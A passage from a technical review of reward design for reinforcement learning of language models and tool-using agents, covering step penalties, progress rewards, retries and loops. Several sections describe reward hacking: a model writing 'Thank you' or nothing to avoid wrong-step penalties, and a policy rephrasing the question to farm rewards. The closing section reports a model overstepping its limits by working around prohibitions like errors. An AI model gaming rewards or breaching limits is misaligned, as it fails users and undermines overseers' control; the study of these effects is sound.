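Taking the minimum removes the bonus for extra steps, but it also removes the reward for recovery. Suppose a bad mistake scores −0.8. The decision to retry gets a return of 0 if every new step is sound, which is the same return as stopping. If the retry contains a step that scores −0.9, that step becomes the new minimum, and the decision to retry gets −0.9. With the minimum alone, retrying after a serious mistake can therefore lose reward but never gain any. A final reward restores the incentive to retry, but in the combined run it applied only to the 10% of problems that came with answers.

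A model can also avoid a low minimum by writing less. At about step 270, the run without final rewards began to earn high step scores while its accuracy dropped sharply. The model had learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all, and so made no wrong steps. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on a PRM. Mixing in a small share of final rewards kept training stable.

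CAPO, the method of Xie and colleagues, keeps the final reward on every problem and subtracts 1 only from tokens in a wrong step. A right final answer gives every token 2, so if the model makes a mistake and recovers, the mistaken tokens get 1 and the rest get 2. A sentence that announces a new approach is not penalized for an error made later in that approach, as it would be under DeepSeekMath's summed step scores.

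The size of the penalty made a modest difference. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on mathematics and general reasoning was 29.4% at a penalty of 1, 28.8% at 0.1 and 27.4% at 5. At a penalty of 5, a wrong step in a correct answer gets −3, less than the 0 given to a correct step in a wrong answer. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B and the moderate penalty, CAPO averaged 34.8% on mathematics, compared with 31.2% for GRPO, and wrote longer answers. These results suggest that penalizing wrong steps need not suppress long reasoning if the final result remains the larger part of the reward.

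Step rewards helped a very small model more. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on school arithmetic. They rewarded one version for the share of its steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, and another only for a correct final answer. The first solved 63.73% of the test problems and the second 53.75%, with one training run each. A third version that combined the two rewards, with 10% of the weight on steps, did worse than either, at 49.30%.

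The step-rewarded model scored better, but its reasoning was less orderly. On 45 problems that the researchers examined more closely, 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the model rewarded on answers. Its solutions also strayed further from the reference length, sometimes repeating steps, despite a penalty for length. Under this rule, adding steps that match the reference can reduce a mistake's effect on the score. For example, four right steps out of five score 0.8, but nine out of ten score 0.9. A sound solution by a different method may match few of the reference calculations, so a model that switched to such a method after a failure could lose reward.

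### Rewards for progress

A correct step can be useless, such as restating the question, while a wrong one can help the model rule out an idea. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that step rewards should therefore measure how much a step changes the chance of a correct final answer.

The obvious choice is the policy's own chance of success, but this adds no new preference. The advantage of a step already measures how much it improves that chance, so on average the extra reward pushes the policy the way the final reward does. Setlur and colleagues instead measure progress under a second policy, the prover, which takes over from the text so far and tries to finish. The update credits a step with

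Q(s, a) + α · A′(s, a)

Here Q is the policy's expected final reward after the step, A′ is the change in the prover's chance of success, and α is the weight on progress.

One convenient prover samples K continuations from the policy and keeps a correct one, if any. If the policy succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. The table applies this formula to the worked example, where q is 0.07 after a failure, 0.1 after the decision to repeat and 0.4 after the decision to switch.

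| Prover | Progress from repeating | Progress from switching |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | +0.03 | +0.33 |
| Best of 4 | +0.09 | +0.62 |
| Best of 32 | +0.06 | +0.10 |

The benefit of switching is easier to see with the best-of-4 prover than with the best-of-32 prover, which succeeds from almost any point in a solution, so its success rate barely differs between switching and not switching. The difference is also small with a very weak prover, because it almost always fails.

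This reward credits each step only for its own progress, and later changes do not cancel that credit, so it is not the neutral shaping described earlier. If the prover is bad at an approach that the policy handles well, the reward discourages the policy from switching to it. The theory in *Rewarding Progress* therefore requires a helpful prover to distinguish between the policy's options without ranking them too differently than the policy does.

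The researchers trained Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, treating each line of a solution as a step. Test accuracy was more than 7% higher with progress rewards than with final rewards alone, and the 2-billion-parameter model learned about six times faster. For both sizes, the best prover was the 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, even though the models being trained soon overtook it.

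Progress rewards also reduced the narrowing described in the Countdown section. With 64 or more samples per problem, the 2-billion-parameter model trained on final rewards solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning. The model trained on progress rewards solved more problems than the one trained on final rewards at every number of samples up to 128. One reason is that progress rewards can strengthen a promising step in a failed attempt, so they can provide a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails.

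A reward for progress has to be based on the change in the chance of success, not the chance itself. When the researchers rewarded each step with a strong prover's chance of success, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. Rephrasing kept that chance high, so each repetition earned another high reward without making any progress.

### Less wasted search

Long reasoning contains a lot of text that gets the model no closer to an answer, including most of the reflections that Kang and colleagues examined. *FoE* (2026) sorts a reasoning model's responses to its own errors into true corrections, fake corrections and refusals to correct. During the first solution, 67.1% of these responses were true corrections and 32.4% were fake. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals dominated.

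Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reasoned for longer than it needed to. They split its reasoning into segments at words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", then stopped it after different numbers of segments and made it answer immediately. Each further segment raised accuracy in solutions with 6 to 10 segments, but in solutions with 41 to 45, accuracy did not rise steadily and sometimes fell. Stopping earlier and taking the most common of several quick answers worked better than continuing.

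They attribute this to final rewards, which strengthen every segment of a successful rollout equally. Their method, MRT, adds a bonus for each segment's progress, defined as the rise in the model's chance of answering correctly if it had to stop there. If a segment raises that chance from 30% to 50%, its bonus is proportional to 0.2. A segment that only restates earlier work gets no bonus, nor does a failed approach that leaves the chance unchanged. But a failed approach can get a bonus if it rules out a tempting wrong answer.

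In the reinforcement learning version, the model stops reasoning after a random number of segments. From that point, half of the new rollouts answer immediately and half continue reasoning, and training compares their rewards. This compares stopping with continuing from the same text almost directly, while whole-rollout GRPO can do so only indirectly.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems for two 1.5-billion-parameter models.

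| Training | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| GRPO, final reward only | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Final reward with a length penalty | 50.8% | not tested |
| MRT | 55.9% | 47.1% |

GRPO and MRT differ by only about one point of accuracy, though both starting models had already learned from reinforcement learning or from a model trained that way. Qu and colleagues report a larger difference in token efficiency, with MRT about 1.5 times as efficient as GRPO. The comparison with the length penalty is more relevant to retrying. Penalizing every token lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, as one would expect if the penalty discouraged useful searches along with useless ones. The progress reward shortened answers without that loss.

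*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) likewise applies its length penalty to unhelpful steps. A step counts as important only if it raises the model's confidence in the right answer above its previous peak. This prevents a model from earning credit by losing confidence and then merely regaining it. But a real repair also gets no credit until confidence passes that peak, so the rule gives less credit for recovery than one that credits every rise and penalizes every fall.

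### Do step rewards contain more information?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage of step scores over a single final score is smaller than it seems. They consider a fixed collection of N rollouts with only each rollout's total reward recorded. The learner searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards sum most closely to the recorded totals, then uses it to fill in the missing step rewards.

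With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(M/δ) / N )

H is the number of steps, and M is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures coverage as the largest factor by which the new policy is more likely than the old one to reach any situation and take a particular action there. The amount of data needed depends on H, C and log M, but for a given C it does not grow exponentially with H. The paper therefore concludes that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in H.

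Those factors can still be large. Keeping the same guarantee with ten times as many steps can require up to a thousand times as many rollouts. Coverage is also a strong assumption for language models. When the situation is the exact text so far, the last situation and action identify the whole rollout, so C has to account for entire solutions and can be enormous. Step data have the same problem, so they don't regain their advantage, but the guarantee is less informative about practice.

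Jia and colleagues also show that rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success, measured under any policy, does not alter which policy is best. Rewarding each step by the chance of success itself can lead to a worse policy, for the same reason as with rephrased questions. If a model has a 90% chance of success and writes five steps that leave that chance unchanged, summing the chances gives a reward of 4.5 for those steps, while summing the changes gives zero.

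The theorem compares two ways of observing the same reward, so it doesn't imply that a policy trained with a penalty for each mistake will behave like one trained on final answers. The penalty changes the goal, which changes the recovery rate at which a retry becomes worthwhile. The model also still has to try things. If the policy that produced the data never switched strategy after a failure, C is infinite for any policy that does, and the guarantee can't be used to tell whether switching would have worked.

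## Tool-using agents: final rewards with and without penalties for failed steps

A tool-using agent often learns from the tool itself that a step has failed. A badly written database query returns an error message, and a search in the wrong place returns nothing. The model therefore relies less on its own judgment than it does in mathematics, where it may fail to recognise a right answer and replace it on a retry. These signals are imperfect, since a query can run without errors and still return the wrong facts. But they make step penalties easy to apply, because a program can count failed calls without a PRM.

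### KnowCoder-A1: answering questions from a knowledge base

In *KnowCoder-A1*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to answer questions from Freebase, a large knowledge base that stores facts as triples, such as a person, the relation "born in" and a city. The agent can look up entity types, search for facts around an entity, and run SPARQL queries. When a query fails, the agent sees the error message and can write another.

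The model first learned to imitate about 1,700 rollouts from stronger models instructed to work by trial and error. The researchers kept only rollouts that reached a correct answer, whether or not any queries failed along the way. The model therefore probably already retried sometimes when it began GRPO training, which used eight rollouts per question.

Many of the questions have several right answers, so the reward measures how well the agent's final list matches the correct one. Let P be the share of listed answers that are right, and R the share of right answers that the agent listed. The answer reward is

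F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

The first phase of training used β = 0.5, which gives more weight to precision (P), and the second used β = 1. An agent that lists only one of two right answers scores 0.83 in the first phase and 0.67 in the second. If it lists both right answers and two wrong ones, it scores 0.56 in the first phase and 0.67 in the second. Correct formatting adds 0.1, up to a total of 1. Failed queries don't affect the reward.

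On GrailQA, the F1 score rose from 63.1 after imitation learning to 80.5 after reinforcement learning. As the reward rose, rollouts had fewer turns and fewer invalid calls. The share of rollouts that found at least one correct answer also grew. This share includes both rollouts that had no errors or empty results and rollouts that recovered from them.

So training on final results does not always lengthen the search, although it did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. This fits the worked example, in which the reward favours retrying after a failure but favours passing on the first attempt even more. The search did not lengthen here despite length weighting in the loss.

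The curves provide less evidence about recovery itself, because the agent has fewer occasions to retry as errors fall, and the growing share of successes includes rollouts in which no retry was needed. Comparing errors with rewards is more informative. Early in training, the agent earned low rewards on questions where it made many errors, but later it earned high rewards on some such questions. This suggests the agent got better at recovering, though the study doesn't report a recovery rate.

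### What penalties for failed calls changed

The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.2 for each call that timed out or used a relation or type that had not yet appeared in the tool results. They capped the total penalty at 0.5. One version used the penalties throughout and another only in the second phase. The table gives the F1 scores on GrailQA and two other question sets, WebQSP and the more complex CWQ.

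| Penalties | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout reinforcement learning | 71.5 | 64.9 | 73.0 |
| In the second phase only | 73.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| None | 77.2 | 68.3 | 80.5 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalties discouraged exploratory rollouts that could have eventually succeeded. They also note that invented terms often come from failed attempts at self-correction, so the penalties probably fell on retries, but they don't report how often the penalized agents retried or recovered. The penalties might also have lowered the scores by punishing correct terms that the model knew from pretraining but the tools had not yet shown.

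The effect also depends on which tokens are penalized for a failed call. The paper does not specify whether the penalties were added to the rollout's total reward or applied only to the failed call. Its formula gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, and the sum is capped, which both suggest that the penalties were added to the total.

If so, penalties could turn a successful recovery into a negative example. Suppose, ignoring the format bonus, that five of eight rollouts find the answer directly, one finds it after inventing three terms, and two fail. Without penalties, the rollout that recovered scores 1 and the mean reward is 0.75. With penalties, it scores 0.5 and the mean is about 0.69. Its advantage is then negative, so the update makes all its tokens less likely, including the query that finally worked. Penalizing only the failed call, as CAPO does with wrong steps in mathematics,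 would not have made that query less likely.

Including penalties in the total reward also lets groups in which every rollout fails change the model, which they otherwise wouldn't. If only one of eight failed rollouts is penalized for inventing a term, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of −2.65 and the others +0.38, the same as if the other seven had succeeded. The update would then reinforce those seven failed rollouts for avoiding the penalty, including any that gave up early.

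The study reports one score for each version and no repeated training runs. The GrailQA score comes from 600 questions, so its standard error is at most about 1.6 points. The 7.5-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, but the 2.4-point gap is not, and the 0.3-point gap on CWQ is too small to be meaningful. The versions rank in the same order on all three datasets, but the scores come from the same three trained models, so an unlucky training run could still explain the ranking. Other changes to the reward had effects of similar size. Without penalties, reversing the order of the two phases lowered the GrailQA score to 76.1.

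The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that penalizing failed steps throughout training hurt this agent, but weak evidence about penalties applied only late in training. It does not show that penalizing failed steps is harmful in general.

### A smaller penalty that helped

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with a different penalty. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks. One received only the task reward, while the other also lost one fortieth of the success reward whenever a step returned an observation the model had already seen in that episode. The table compares them on 128 episodes in familiar scenes after 100 training steps.

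| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% |
| Invalid actions after the first, per episode | 9.87 | 4.65 |
| Invalid actions followed directly by a valid one | 47.2% | 59.9% |

The penalized agent also completed considerably more tasks, and the results in unfamiliar scenes were similar. The last row measures whether the next action was possible, not whether it led to success. The comparison uses one training run per version.

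Several differences from KnowCoder-A1 could explain the opposite result. In ALFWorld, failed actions tend to return the same message, so the first failure in an episode carries no penalty and later ones carry a small one. A new approach that reveals something new is not penalized. KnowCoder-A1 penalized an invented term by 0.2 the first time, even if it was part of a new approach.

PPO also counts only rewards from the current step onwards, so the penalty for a failed step does not count against the recovery that follows it. The failed episodes that Dupty and colleagues describe run until the step limit, so the agent apparently could not avoid the penalty by giving up.

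An agent that repeated an observation on 59% of 50 steps would incur penalties totaling about three quarters of the reward for success. What the agent had to do to avoid the penalty may therefore matter as much as the penalty's size.

### LOOP: giving up less often

Other evidence comes from AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps for tasks such as email, payments and shopping. The agent calls the apps' 457 functions by writing Python code. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on just 72 AppWorld tasks.

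LOOP is a form of PPO without a critic. It runs six rollouts for each task, and the baseline for each rollout is the mean reward of the other five. The reward is the share of a task's tests that the agent passes. This is an outcome reward, but an agent can earn part of it without completing the task.

Training raised the success rate from 39.2% to 71.3% on the normal test tasks, and from 21.0% to 45.7% on harder ones that included unfamiliar apps. The researchers also compared the model's behaviour on a separate set of tasks before and after training.

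| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of giving up after a failed call | 0.23 | 0.076 |
| Execution errors per turn | 0.23 | 0.082 |
| Documentation lookups per rollout | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Uses of the word "dummy" per rollout | 0.18 | 0.029 |

In one task, the original model had to find the user's roommates. Its search of the phone app failed because it had not supplied an access token. It concluded that it could not use the app and moved on to another part of the task. In a similar task, the trained model responded to a failed search by logging in to the phone app and searching its contacts again. This falls between repeating the same step and changing approach completely, because the model fixed the cause of the failure before retrying.

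The word "dummy" usually marked a made-up password or other placeholder. The trained model looked up the real value instead. Training reduced both the number of errors and the tendency to give up after one, though the reward had no term for either. The researchers describe this as learning to recover from setbacks, but they measured how often the model gave up, not how often its retries succeeded.

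Imitation worked much worse. A model fine-tuned on AppWorld's solutions succeeded on 6.2% of the normal test tasks, far below the untrained model. Those solutions contain few errors to recover from, but their style may also have differed too much from the model's usual way of working. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful rollouts gave a success rate of 47.9%.

Training on final results need not reduce a model to a single approach, though the evidence here comes from one task. The trained model succeeded in 98 of 100 rollouts on that task, and 94 of these used different sequences of calls. The rollouts fell into four general strategies, such as searching the phone contacts for roommates or starting from the payment app's feed.

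### All-or-nothing rewards with larger groups

LOOP gave partial credit, so it didn't show whether an agent could learn such long tasks from success or failure alone. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller Qwen3-14B on AppWorld with a reward of 1 if every test passed and 0 otherwise. They used no fine-tuning on examples and no step rewards. With up to 50 turns per task, success on the normal test rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. With 100 turns and a longer context at test time, the trained model averaged 83.2%. A single run scored 86.9% and topped the public leaderboard in February 2026.

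The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time and trained again. The table gives the average success rate over four test runs with up to 50 turns.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5% |
| Partial credit for tests passed | 77.7% |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 74.1% |
| Hardest training tasks removed | 73.5% |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% |
| Groups of 8 rollouts instead of 32 | 63.1% |
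| Two updates from each batch instead of one | 62.1% |

Group size and the number of updates mattered most. On a task that the model solves once in twenty attempts, about two thirds of groups of eight give no signal, but only 19% of groups of 32 do. To get a mixed group with probability τ on a task with a low success rate p, one needs roughly

n = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

rollouts, which is about 31 for τ = 0.8 and p = 0.05. This may also explain why removing the hardest tasks hurt here, whereas the LOOP team had left them out of training. In the larger groups, the hardest tasks went on producing mixed results long after the model had mastered the easy ones.

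The ablation does not prove that mixed groups caused the whole gain, because the version with groups of eight was also trained on only a quarter as many rollouts. The other large drop also has more than one possible cause. Splitting each batch into two updates means the second update uses rollouts from a slightly older policy, but it also doubles the number of updates and makes each one noisier. By the end, this version's token choices were far less varied than the full method's, as were those of the version without the KL penalty. A policy whose choices have narrowed this much may have fewer alternatives to try after a failure.

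Partial credit made the least difference. The full method scored 1.8 points higher than the version with partial credit. That gap is too small to trust with one training run per version, but it suggests that partial credit is unnecessary when groups are large. Averaging the loss within each rollout, the same length weighting as in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero debate, lowered the score by 5.4 points.

Faults in the environment also affected results. If a server crashes while an agent is working, an all-or-nothing reward scores the rollout as a failure, and training discourages every decision in it. Before Pu and colleagues stabilized their servers and excluded such rollouts, similar training runs stalled at about 47%. Afterwards, comparable methods reached 73–74%.

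The same principles raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, from 31.3% to 47.9%. The final reward was −0.2 if the agent produced no usable patch, so giving up without a patch scored worse than submitting a wrong one. The study did not measure how often agents retried or recovered in either setting, and it did not test penalties for failed steps.

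### Why agents repeat themselves

Agents trained only on final rewards can still repeat many steps pointlessly. In the ALFWorld comparison, more than half the steps of the agent trained without the penalty returned something it had already seen. The worked example helps explain why. Suppose an agent repeats a failed call, gets the same error and is back where it started with one fewer step left. Its chance of success is almost the same, so the recovery rate for repeating is only just below V, the average over all its options. The training update depends on that difference, so it barely discourages repeating unless the step limit is near. A penalty of 0.025 for each repeat makes the difference larger.

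Agents are more likely to repeat actions when they lose the record of earlier ones. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a tool call that an agent repeats with the same inputs and the same result. The repeated call need not be an error. In one example, an agent searches a grid for unvisited servers and gets the same server each time because it never marks that server as visited.

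Long tasks often force an agent to replace its earlier history with a summary. On CodeGym, a set of programming problems turned into tool-use tasks, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries. To test the cause, researchers took 300 points from such rollouts and either kept or deleted the record of the agent's latest call. The agent immediately repeated that call 3.3% of the time when the record was kept and 48.8% when it was deleted.

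The agent also looped when it had its full history, so a missing record is not the only cause. Blocking repeated calls and returning the earlier result did not stop the agent from proposing them. It proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks with the block and 69.8% without it.

Tasks with loops failed 85% of the time, compared with 68% for the rest. This is partly because agents get stuck on harder tasks, as with retries in mathematics. The models in this study had not trained on CodeGym's final rewards, so their loops are not evidence that such training causes repetition.

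DeLoop trains a model on pairs of its own actions to prefer the next different, non-looping action over the repeated call. It reduced the share of tasks with loops from 57.3% to 6.1%, while GRPO with a penalty for each looping call reduced it to 15.0%. The success rate hardly changed, from 25.1% before training to 25.9% with DeLoop and 24.7% with GRPO. The next table shows why fewer loops need not mean better recovery, by listing the action each model chose at 250 points where the original agent had looped.

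| Next action | Before training | DeLoop | GRPO with a loop penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 15.6% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Take the action that later broke the loop | 20.8% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| Take another action | 45.2% | 33.2% | 32.0% |
| Finish the task | 3.6% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Write something unreadable | 14.8% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

Both methods made the model repeat itself less, but it mostly finished the task instead of trying something else. The agent may sometimes finish because it already has enough information to answer, rather than because it is giving up. Still, discouraging repetition is clearly not the same as teaching an agent to switch strategy. Larger models gained more from DeLoop, with success rising from 45.1% to 52.3% at 14 billion parameters and from 37.7% to 44.8% at 32 billion.

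The researchers did not train with GRPO on task success because they expected rewards to vary too little within each group. Even when they rewarded the agent at each step for choosing the reference action, rewards differed within only 2.7% of groups.

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *RAGEN*, describe a form of repetition that does develop during training. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on three small games, and in most runs success improved at first and then collapsed. In one game, the model chose between two slot machines called Dragon and Phoenix. It initially gave varied reasons for its choice, but after 150 training steps it wrote nearly the same sentence every time, saying it would pick Dragon. The researchers call this the Echo Trap. The model repeats the same reasoning across many rollouts, rather than one failed action within a rollout.

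The differences between rewards in a group often shrank before performance fell. In a PPO run on Frozen Lake, a game of crossing slippery ice, these differences dropped sharply at about step 40, and the average reward collapsed at about step 90. Training only on the half of the starting positions with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse for the full 200 steps. This is evidence that small reward differences are a cause of the collapse, though selecting positions this way also changes which ones the model learns from.

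Low recovery rates probably made matters worse in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one pushed into a corner is stuck. Every later option then has a recovery rate of zero, so a reward for solving the puzzle is the same whichever option the model picks. The Sokoban reward also subtracted 0.1 for each move. If all 16 rollouts in a group fail and one makes a single move fewer than the others, GRPO gives it the same advantage as a lone success, about +3.87. The update would then make that rollout's actions more likely, even though they failed to solve the puzzle.

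These models were very small, and their success in Sokoban stayed low. Pu and colleagues show that larger models can train on much longer tasks without collapsing, as long as groups stay informative and the policy stays varied.

### Errors and prohibitions

An error means an action did not work, while a prohibition means the agent should not take the action even if it would work. Both can appear to the agent as a refused request, and rewarding only the final result strengthens any successful way around either. Training distinguishes them only if breaking the prohibition lowers the reward. AppWorld's tests do this for one kind of rule, because they check for changes the user did not ask for. A LOOP agent that fails one of these checks loses part of its reward, and an agent trained by Pu and colleagues loses all of it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports cases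 in which the model overstepped its limits while trying to complete difficult tasks. These cases show that a capable agent can work around a limit as it would an error, but they do not show that final rewards caused this. Finding the cause would require comparing models trained with and without a penalty for breaking rules, which reports about one finished model cannot do.
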